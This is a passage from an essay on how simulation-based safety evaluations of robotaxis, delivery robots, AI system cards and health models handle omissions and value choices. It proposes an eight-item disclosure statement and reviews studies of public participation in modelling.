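| Population | Yes: fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona | No: neither ages nor dialects |
| Outcomes | Yes: collisions and the risk of serious injury | Yes: replies that break OpenAI's policies |
| Adding up | Yes: crashes prevented and the reduction in risk | Yes: the share of replies that comply |
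| Omissions and reasons | Partly: it measures how the car responds to a conflict, not whether it avoids one | Partly: the rates don't represent average use |
| Who decided | Waymo researchers, as authors | OpenAI, as publisher |

The driving study discloses more, partly because it is a research paper and partly because it took its cases from existing crash records, which are easy to describe and hard to criticise as biased. But those records cover only fatal crashes with human drivers, so they can't include harms that human drivers seldom cause but a robotaxi might, such as blocking a fire engine.

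None of the rules above clearly required either company to do better. The study covers crashes in the United States, which has so far only consulted on the global regulation. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and accessible design, but it is taking comments until July 2027. The EU's code might not help with the system card either, since self-harm and emotional reliance are not among the four risks that developers must always assess. An ODD description would have helped most, because its second part would have required OpenAI to list the traits of its simulated users or show that it had given them none.

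### Why the rules favour realism

Most of these rules are much stricter about whether a simulation is accurate than about whether it contains the right things. The vehicle rules, with their comparisons between track and simulator, are the clearest example, but 7009B has the same emphasis. The *Reality Gap* survey warns that agreement between simulation and reality is "only one part of this assessment". The choice of scenarios, the pass criterion and the untested conditions also affect what a reader may conclude. TRACE, STREAM and the NIST sentence on unmeasured risks are exceptions, but following them is voluntary.

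One reason is practical. Regulators can set a tolerance for the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 metres and apply it to every manufacturer. To set one for people missing from a simulation, they would first have to decide which people it must include, a value judgment they may feel they have no mandate to make.

The industry's second reason, given by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, is that safety cases must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, with no guidance on how many are enough. The Alliance fears "an infinite test space". That concern is fair for testing, but reporting takes less work, since a manufacturer can admit that it left out wheelchair users without simulating any. A weaker form of the objection still applies to reporting, because the list of everything a simulation leaves out is also infinite. A rule that said "state all omissions" would produce pages of irrelevant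 ones.

Regulators can avoid this problem by setting a minimum list, as the EU does in part with its traffic scenarios. The manufacturer then has to include each item or explain why it is missing. A fixed list goes out of date quickly, and some manufacturers will treat it as all they have to do. Its advantage is that a committee debates who belongs on the list, publishes its minutes, and lets outsiders take part.

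In May 2026, a month before the vote on the UN regulations, a representative of Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that a table in an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. A car therefore had to cope with a deer in the road, whether or not the definition included animals. But a simulator can include a deer because hitting one damages the car and hurts its passengers, or because being hit is bad for the deer. Only the second reason would lead anyone to record the deer's injuries. Some of the experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the question in Brussels in July, after the vote.

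## Writing the disclosure statement

A disclosure statement is the part of an evaluation report where the simulator's builders give the reasons for their design choices. Readers can't tell from the program alone why, for example, the builders put a deer in the road. The statement covers what the simulation includes, what it leaves out and why, and which harms it therefore cannot show. No current rule clearly requires all of this, so evaluators who want to provide it need their own list of what to disclose.

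### Eight items

1. The decision that the evaluation serves, such as whether to allow 20 robots on the high street for a year. Readers need it to judge whether everything else in the statement is adequate for that purpose.
2. The simulated agents, population and outcomes included. Numbers and sources belong here too, since a street with two wheelchair users and a street with 200 both "include" them.
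3. What the builders left out, and whether they had no data, couldn't afford it or judged it minor. A critic needs the reason to know how to respond. She can offer data, offer money or dispute the judgment.
4. How the evaluators added up the outcomes, and the pass mark. They should also state when they set the mark, because one chosen after the results proves little.
5. The reference model and its starting conditions. The comparison after the Santa Monica crash depended on both, since the modelled driver apparently started at the robotaxi's speed.
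6. The harms that the evaluation cannot show. This overlaps with the omissions, but it describes people instead of parts of a program. Few readers will work out for themselves that "dry pavements only" means nobody knows whether a robot will slide into someone's legs on ice.
7. The choices that reversed the result when the evaluators changed them. A pass that survives every change is stronger than one that depends on a single setting, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.
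8. Who made the choices, whom they consulted and which advice they rejected. Readers can then see whether the people who chose had something to gain.

Some modellers already write statements like these. *Development of an asthma policy model for Canada* (2026) describes LEAP, a program that simulates asthma in the Canadian population. It follows diagnosed asthma instead of true asthma, which doctors would have to establish with lung tests. The paper explains that diagnosed cases were enough for the first questions LEAP was meant to answer, which were about preventing future cases, but that questions about screening would require true cases. A health official can tell from this that she shouldn't use the current version to plan a screening programme.

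A second paper on the same program, *Impact analysis of infant antibiotic exposure on the burden of asthma*, describes who made the design choices. A steering committee of economic modellers, allergists and lung specialists guided the work. Several rounds of a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions repeatedly until they agree, also informed the design. Readers can notice that the description mentions no patients only because it names the professions involved.

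### A filled-in example

Suppose the robot company has repaired its simulation and tests the robots again. With invented figures, its statement might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the council should allow 20 robots on the high street for one year. |
| Included | One street with four dropped kerbs, dry and in daylight, with 400 cars an hour. It contains 490 adult walkers and 10 wheelchair users, whose speeds come from 14 volunteers. We also ran 1,000 crossings in which a wheelchair user met a robot at the kerb. We recorded collisions and hold-ups, meaning time that a wheelchair user spent in the road because a robot was on the ramp. |
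| Left out | Blind pedestrians (no data on how they move around robots). Ice (six weeks of extra programming). Shops' lost trade (we judged it minor). |
| Adding up and pass mark | We set two limits before the scored runs and did not combine them: under 1 collision per 1,000 km, and under 10 hold-ups of more than 10 seconds per 1,000 crossings. The robots had 0.2 collisions and 2 hold-ups, so they passed. |
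| Reference model | A simulated courier with a trolley, who starts at the shop door and chooses where to wait. The courier caused 1 hold-up per 1,000 crossings. |
| Harms we cannot show | Blind people tripping over a waiting robot. Robots sliding into people on ice. People staying away because the robots frighten them. |
| Choices that reversed the result | Counting hold-ups of more than 5 seconds gave 14 per 1,000, a fail. Raising traffic to 700 cars an hour gave 31, also a fail. |
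| Who chose | Two of our engineers chose the contents and their manager set the limits. We paid five wheelchair users to watch 12 trial runs. They asked for a 5-second limit, and we kept 10. We did not consult any blind people. |

The two reversals call for different responses. The council can count the cars, and if the street carries 700 an hour only on Saturdays, it could allow the robots on the other days. But it can't determine by counting whether five seconds among moving traffic is too long.

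A company could fill in the same items and disclose almost nothing:

| Item | Weak version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | "No simulation can capture every aspect of the real world." | "We left out blind pedestrians because we had no data on how they move around robots." |
| Reference model | "The robots performed comparably to a human courier." | "The courier starts at the shop door and chooses where to wait. The robots caused twice as many hold-ups." |
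| Who chose | "We consulted stakeholders throughout." | "Five wheelchair users asked for a 5-second limit, and we kept 10." |

An evaluator can check whether a sentence is specific enough by asking if another company could paste it into its own report unchanged. Another company could do that with all three weak versions.

The word "stakeholders" is particularly suspect. *Towards socially robust policy modelling* (Stewart, Dewison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers that reported involving the public or other outsiders in computer models for policy. Two of the papers gave no detail beyond that word, and most had involved only people who took part because of their jobs. "Participatory" can be just as vague. *Participatory Mathematical Modeling Approach for Policymaking* (2023) describes a COVID-19 project in Jordan whose listed participants were health officials, World Health Organization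 staff and modellers.

### Values that no list can reach

Winsberg argued in 2012 that values become embedded in the "nooks and crannies" of complex models, a phrase that Harvard and Winsberg quote. If nobody can fully track how the builders' priorities affected the results, a disclosure statement will list only the visible choices.

Winsberg and Harvard add what they call the *inarticulability thesis*, which holds that model-builders can rarely put into words all the beliefs and values behind their choices. They begin with a simple case. A modeller must represent something in one of two ways, R₁ or R₂, and either may lead her to overestimate or underestimate a danger. She should prefer R₁ if

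U₁P₁ + U₂(1 − P₁) > U₁P₂ + U₂(1 − P₂)

Here *U₁* and *U₂* are the values she puts on overestimating and underestimating, and *P₁* and *P₂* are the chances of overestimating with R₁ and R₂. The inequality simplifies to

(U₁ − U₂)(P₁ − P₂) > 0

If she thinks underestimating is the worse mistake, she should pick whichever option is more likely to overestimate, and she doesn't need exact figures to do so. Real choices are harder because errors come in many sizes, so it matters how much worse one mistake is than another. Modellers also have to make many choices at once, as CovidSim's builders did.

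One of those choices was which data to use to estimate how deadly COVID-19 was. In early 2020, Ferguson's team could have used data from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which everyone had taken a test but few people were middle-aged. It chose data from Hubei in China, where the number of deaths was roughly known but the number of infections was not. To estimate infections, the team used tests on 689 people flown home from the region, six of whom tested positive. One more positive test would have cut every estimated death rate by a seventh. The Hubei data implied a death rate about twice as high as the one seen on the ship.

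The team was fairly open about its choice of data. Winsberg and Harvard argue that this was not enough, because members of the public still couldn't tell whether they would have made the same choice. To tell, they would have had to know how the team weighed a death from COVID-19 against a lost job or a lost year of school. (The higher rate turned out to be closer to what later studies found.)

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by disclosing the consequences of her choices rather than her motives. If the council knows that a limit of 5 seconds changes the result from a pass to a fail, it can decide for itself how to weigh a frightened wheelchair user against a late parcel, without knowing how the company's manager weighed them.

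Harvard and Winsberg, in *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling* (2024), offer a way to decide where to start. They call a decision *pivotal* if the best choice is uncertain, if it will greatly affect the results, or if team members would probably disagree about it. Their example, from the LEAP project, is how severe to assume Canada's future wildfires will be. Starting with pivotal decisions also keeps the statement short. A reader who spent a minute on each of CovidSim's 940 inputs would need more than 15 hours, but she could read about five reversals in a few minutes.

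This reply doesn't work for small choices that all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose 20 settings in the robot test each lower the rate of hold-ups by 5 per cent, compared with an equally defensible alternative. Together they multiply the rate by 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so a rate of 14 per 1,000 becomes 5 and the robots pass. Undoing any one of the 20 raises the rate only to 5.3, so none of them would count as a choice that reversed the result.

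The evaluator can detect this with one extra set of runs in which every doubtful setting is chosen to disfavor the robots. But those runs may be so pessimistic that no robot could pass, and she can only adjust settings she knows about. In an old simulator with many authors, she won't find some of the settings hidden in what Winsberg calls the nooks and crannies.

### Box-ticking, unread statements and gaming

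Companies might fill in the eight items by rote, as they can with sustainability reports. The reversals are the best protection, because a company has to run the simulation again to find them, and an assessor with access to it can repeat one of those runs in an afternoon. If the company reports 31 hold-ups at 700 cars an hour and the assessor gets 90, she has reason to doubt everything else in the statement. But this works only where somebody has the access and the time to check, and a small town council may have neither.

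Harvard and Winsberg suggest that modellers who find it hard to be open about a decision should be open about the difficulty. A sentence such as "This setting came with the simulator and we don't know why it is 0.7" is embarrassing to write but more useful than a polished paragraph.

Others doubt that many people could use a statement even if it were honest. Some philosophers hope that if scientists are open about their value judgments, readers can "backtrack" to the point where they disagree and draw their own conclusions. Harvard and Winsberg cite a reply by the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder, who questions how many people have the time and skill to do that. His doubt is well founded for a full technical report, but a 300-word statement takes much less time and skill to read. A disability group or a local newspaper can also read it for people who never will. The omissions and the names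 of those consulted are easy to follow, though the arithmetic of the pass mark is harder.

Understanding a choice doesn't give anyone the power to change it, either. Harvard and Winsberg point out that a model can be transparent and still reflect the wrong values, so transparency must come with at least a commitment to revise the model in some circumstances. The robot company could promise to rerun the test if the council rejects its limits.

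A list of untested harms might also help developers who want to do only what the test rewards. This matters little when a company tests its own robots, because it already knows what it left out. It is more serious for public benchmarks, where many developers see the same list. An evaluator can name the untested harms but keep some scenarios in reserve. Suppose she has ten in reserve, a robot would fail three of them, and she draws two at random. The chance of catching at least one failure is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or 53 per cent, which should discourage developers from ignoring the listed harms. For tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, publishing a list of gaps could itself be dangerous, so the full statement probably belongs with a regulator.

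### The demand for a say in the choices

A disclosure statement lets people object after the builders have made their choices. Harvard and colleagues, who analysed the vaccination model and listed the traits and outcomes the model left out, want the public to help make such choices. They follow Heather Douglas, who wrote that public values should come "into the heart of technical judgment". They argue, roughly, that modelling requires value judgments from beginning to end, and that nobody is better equipped than anyone else to make them. If modellers make them alone, the argument goes, a small group imposes its values on everybody, so the public should take part throughout the modelling instead of waiting to debate what to do with the results.

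The most debatable part is the claim that everyone is equally equipped to make these judgments. An engineer has no special authority on whether five seconds in traffic is too long, but someone who has waited there knows something that most people don't. This is a reason to involve the people who could get hurt, and they may not be the same group as the general public.

Harvard and Winsberg sort the proposals in this debate by whose values should guide a model, and find problems with all of them.

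| Whose values | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' | They make the choices already and know the model | The public may not share their values |
| Philosophers' | They are trained to examine ethical arguments | They disagree, so the advice depends on whom the team asks |
| The general public's | Policies affect everyone | The public may be divided, or the majority prejudiced |
| Users' | The work is a service to them | For public policy, the users are often the general public again |

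The problem with majorities is acute in the case of the robots. If 2 per cent of people on the high street use wheelchairs, a random panel of 20 has a two in three chance of including no wheelchair users. In a town-wide vote, wheelchair users would lose to people who like cheap deliveries. Schroeder suggests filtering out racist, sexist and similarly illegitimate values, and giving extra weight to minorities who face discrimination. According to Harvard and Winsberg, the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan objects that someone would have to make a moral judgment about which values to filter out, and that it is unclear why the majority would agree to the extra weight.

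Timing is another difficulty. Wendy Parker proposes that, before the work starts, users give scientists a brief stating what they want to know and which errors they most want to avoid. Harvard and Winsberg reply that a useful brief would need far more detail than users can supply. Suppose wheelchair users tell the engineers that wrongly calling the robots safe is worse than wrongly calling them dangerous. If the engineers followed that instruction above all else, they would build a test that every robot fails. The engineers would need to know how much worse the first error is, and few people can say before they have seen a single run.

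It also has to be clear what happens when the participants and the modellers disagree. The five wheelchair users in the example asked for one limit, but the modellers used another. Disclosure makes that visible, but the users might reasonably wonder why they were consulted.

### What happened when modellers tried it

Few modellers have given the public much of a role. Of the 26 papers in Stewart and colleagues' review, 17 involved professionals, seven involved people who represented a community without pay, three involved members of the public with relevant experience, and one involved the general public. (A paper could count more than once.) Most involvement came early, when teams were deciding what a model should contain. Only one paper described members of the public helping to turn those ideas into numbers and equations. None gave an example of modellers changing something in response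 to feedback on a test run.

Epidemic modelling looks similar. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* (2025) found outside input in 15 of 33 studies. Only one study, a Canadian project on pandemic influenza, reported working with an affected population, in this case an indigenous community.

Stewart and colleagues identify only one project that gave lay people an active role in decisions. Eight residents of a town that often flooded joined a group of academics in a single research team. They treated the flood model as something to criticise and argue over, and their knowledge of the area helped shape the work.

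Later studies have looked at how participants experience such projects. Vriens, Valkenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder Experiences in Participatory Mental Health Model Development*, involved 43 people in designing a Dutch model of young people's mental health. The participants included people who had had mental health problems when young, other young adults, professionals and researchers. Those with personal experience often felt that the model was partly theirs. Some participants doubted that their contributions were valid, and researchers and professionals complained that they couldn't see how the team, which kept the final say, had used their input.

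Attendance fell from 37 in the first round to 12 in the third. It fell more steeply among professionals and researchers (from 22 to 5) than among lay participants, who were young adults and people with personal experience (from 15 to 7). These figures, which Vriens and colleagues report, are evidence against their suggestion that lay participants may be harder to retain.

A British project kept more of its participants. *Evaluating participant experiences of Community Panels to scrutinise policy modelling* (Stewart and Such, 2024) describes three panels of people with experience of disadvantage, who advised on models of health inequality. Seven of the 27 members left over about two and a half years, mostly because of new jobs or poor health. The panels helped to choose what the models would measure and to find factors missing from causal diagrams.

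An early online session on a diagram with hundreds of points went badly. A later session, where members sat around tables with blank paper and started from their own experience of housing, worked much better. One participant still thought it unnecessary to show the panels how the models worked, while another was pleased to see the "inner workings". For the robots, this suggests asking wheelchair users about their last bad crossing before showing them a simulation.

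When 32 people in Glasgow with insecure incomes helped plan a model of income policy and health, practical arrangements made a surprising difference. Hamilton, Fergie and colleagues (2026) report in *Dividends and Disconnects* that people arrived late at workshops on the university campus, and some weren't sure they were allowed in. A workshop at a community centre was full from the start. Payment was difficult because British welfare rules treat even shopping vouchers as earnings, so people could lose benefits by taking part.

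These studies make a good case that involvement is possible and that many participants value it. They provide much less evidence that it leads to better models. Hamilton and colleagues report that their team changed or added to its plans after the workshops, but nobody has compared the result with what the modellers would have built alone. The comparison of two independently written lists of missing harms would be an easy first step. Some teams already ask participants whether a model omits anything important, as *Using routine health care data to develop and validate a system dynamics simulation model* (2025) did in its study of frailty in old age. It invited 61 professionals and 8 members of the public, and about half of them came.

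### Leaving the choices to officials or evaluators

Elected councils and the officials who answer to them have a stronger claim to make these judgments than any panel, because voters can remove a councillor and journalists can question her. Nobody can hold five volunteers responsible for a bad pass mark. Public involvement is also slow, and Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who supports it, concedes that her methods would be "expensive, difficult to realize, and uncertain in their fruitfulness".

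Britain's decision to vaccinate children against COVID-19 shows how officials can take over a value judgment from experts. White (2025) traces the steps in *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice*. In September 2021, the committee that advises the government on vaccines considered whether to vaccinate healthy children aged 12 to 15. It decided to count only direct benefits to their health, found these slightly greater than the known harms, and voted against recommending vaccination on that basis. It said it did not oppose a programme, and suggested that the government ask the country's four chief medical officers about missed schooling. The officers took missed schooling into account as well and recommended vaccination.

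Adding one outcome changed the verdict, which was possible because the committee had openly said it left that outcome out. White argues that the dispute was mainly about which benefits should count and for whom, a question that people can discuss without scientific training. The American committee had recommended vaccination in May partly because it also counted reduced spread in the wider community.

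Even so, the handover had a weakness that a simulator would make worse. The British committee had received no evidence on schooling, so the chief medical officers had to find it elsewhere. A council can't weigh an outcome that the simulator never recorded, so officials have to state which outcomes they care about before the runs, and they may not want to. Several policymakers invited by Vriens and colleagues declined because the sessions didn't fit their role and they felt they knew too little about the subject.

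Independent evaluators have the knowledge to write the statement, and they gain nothing if the system passes. In Harvard and Winsberg's wildfire example, worse fires make air filters look like better value. A modeller who assumes that fires will become far more severe may simply be preparing for the worst, but the same assumption looks like manipulation if a filter manufacturer paid for the model. Independence removes that suspicion, but it doesn't make evaluators representative, since they are also a small group of specialists with their own values. Fixed professional standards would limit their discretion, but Harvard and Winsberg doubt that any standard could be detailed enough to settle every choice.

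Harvard and Winsberg conclude that teams should combine methods and decide at the start which choices to handle in which way. The whole team, including patients or other outsiders, can make some of them together. Others can follow guidelines or outside advice settled beforehand, and modellers can make the rest alone and disclose them. They accept that involving everybody in everything would probably cost more than it is worth. The robot test might divide like this:

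| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which harms to record, and how long a hold-up is too long | People who could get hurt make proposals; the council decides and publishes its reasons |
| How much traffic and what weather to test | An independent evaluator, using published guidance and local counts |
| How often the program updates each robot's position | The engineers, who disclose it if it changes the result |

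This gives the affected people less than Harvard and colleagues ask for, because the council could still overrule them. But the company's manager could no longer overrule them alone. The council would have to choose publicly between 5 seconds and 10 seconds, before anyone knew that the robots would fail at one and pass at the other.
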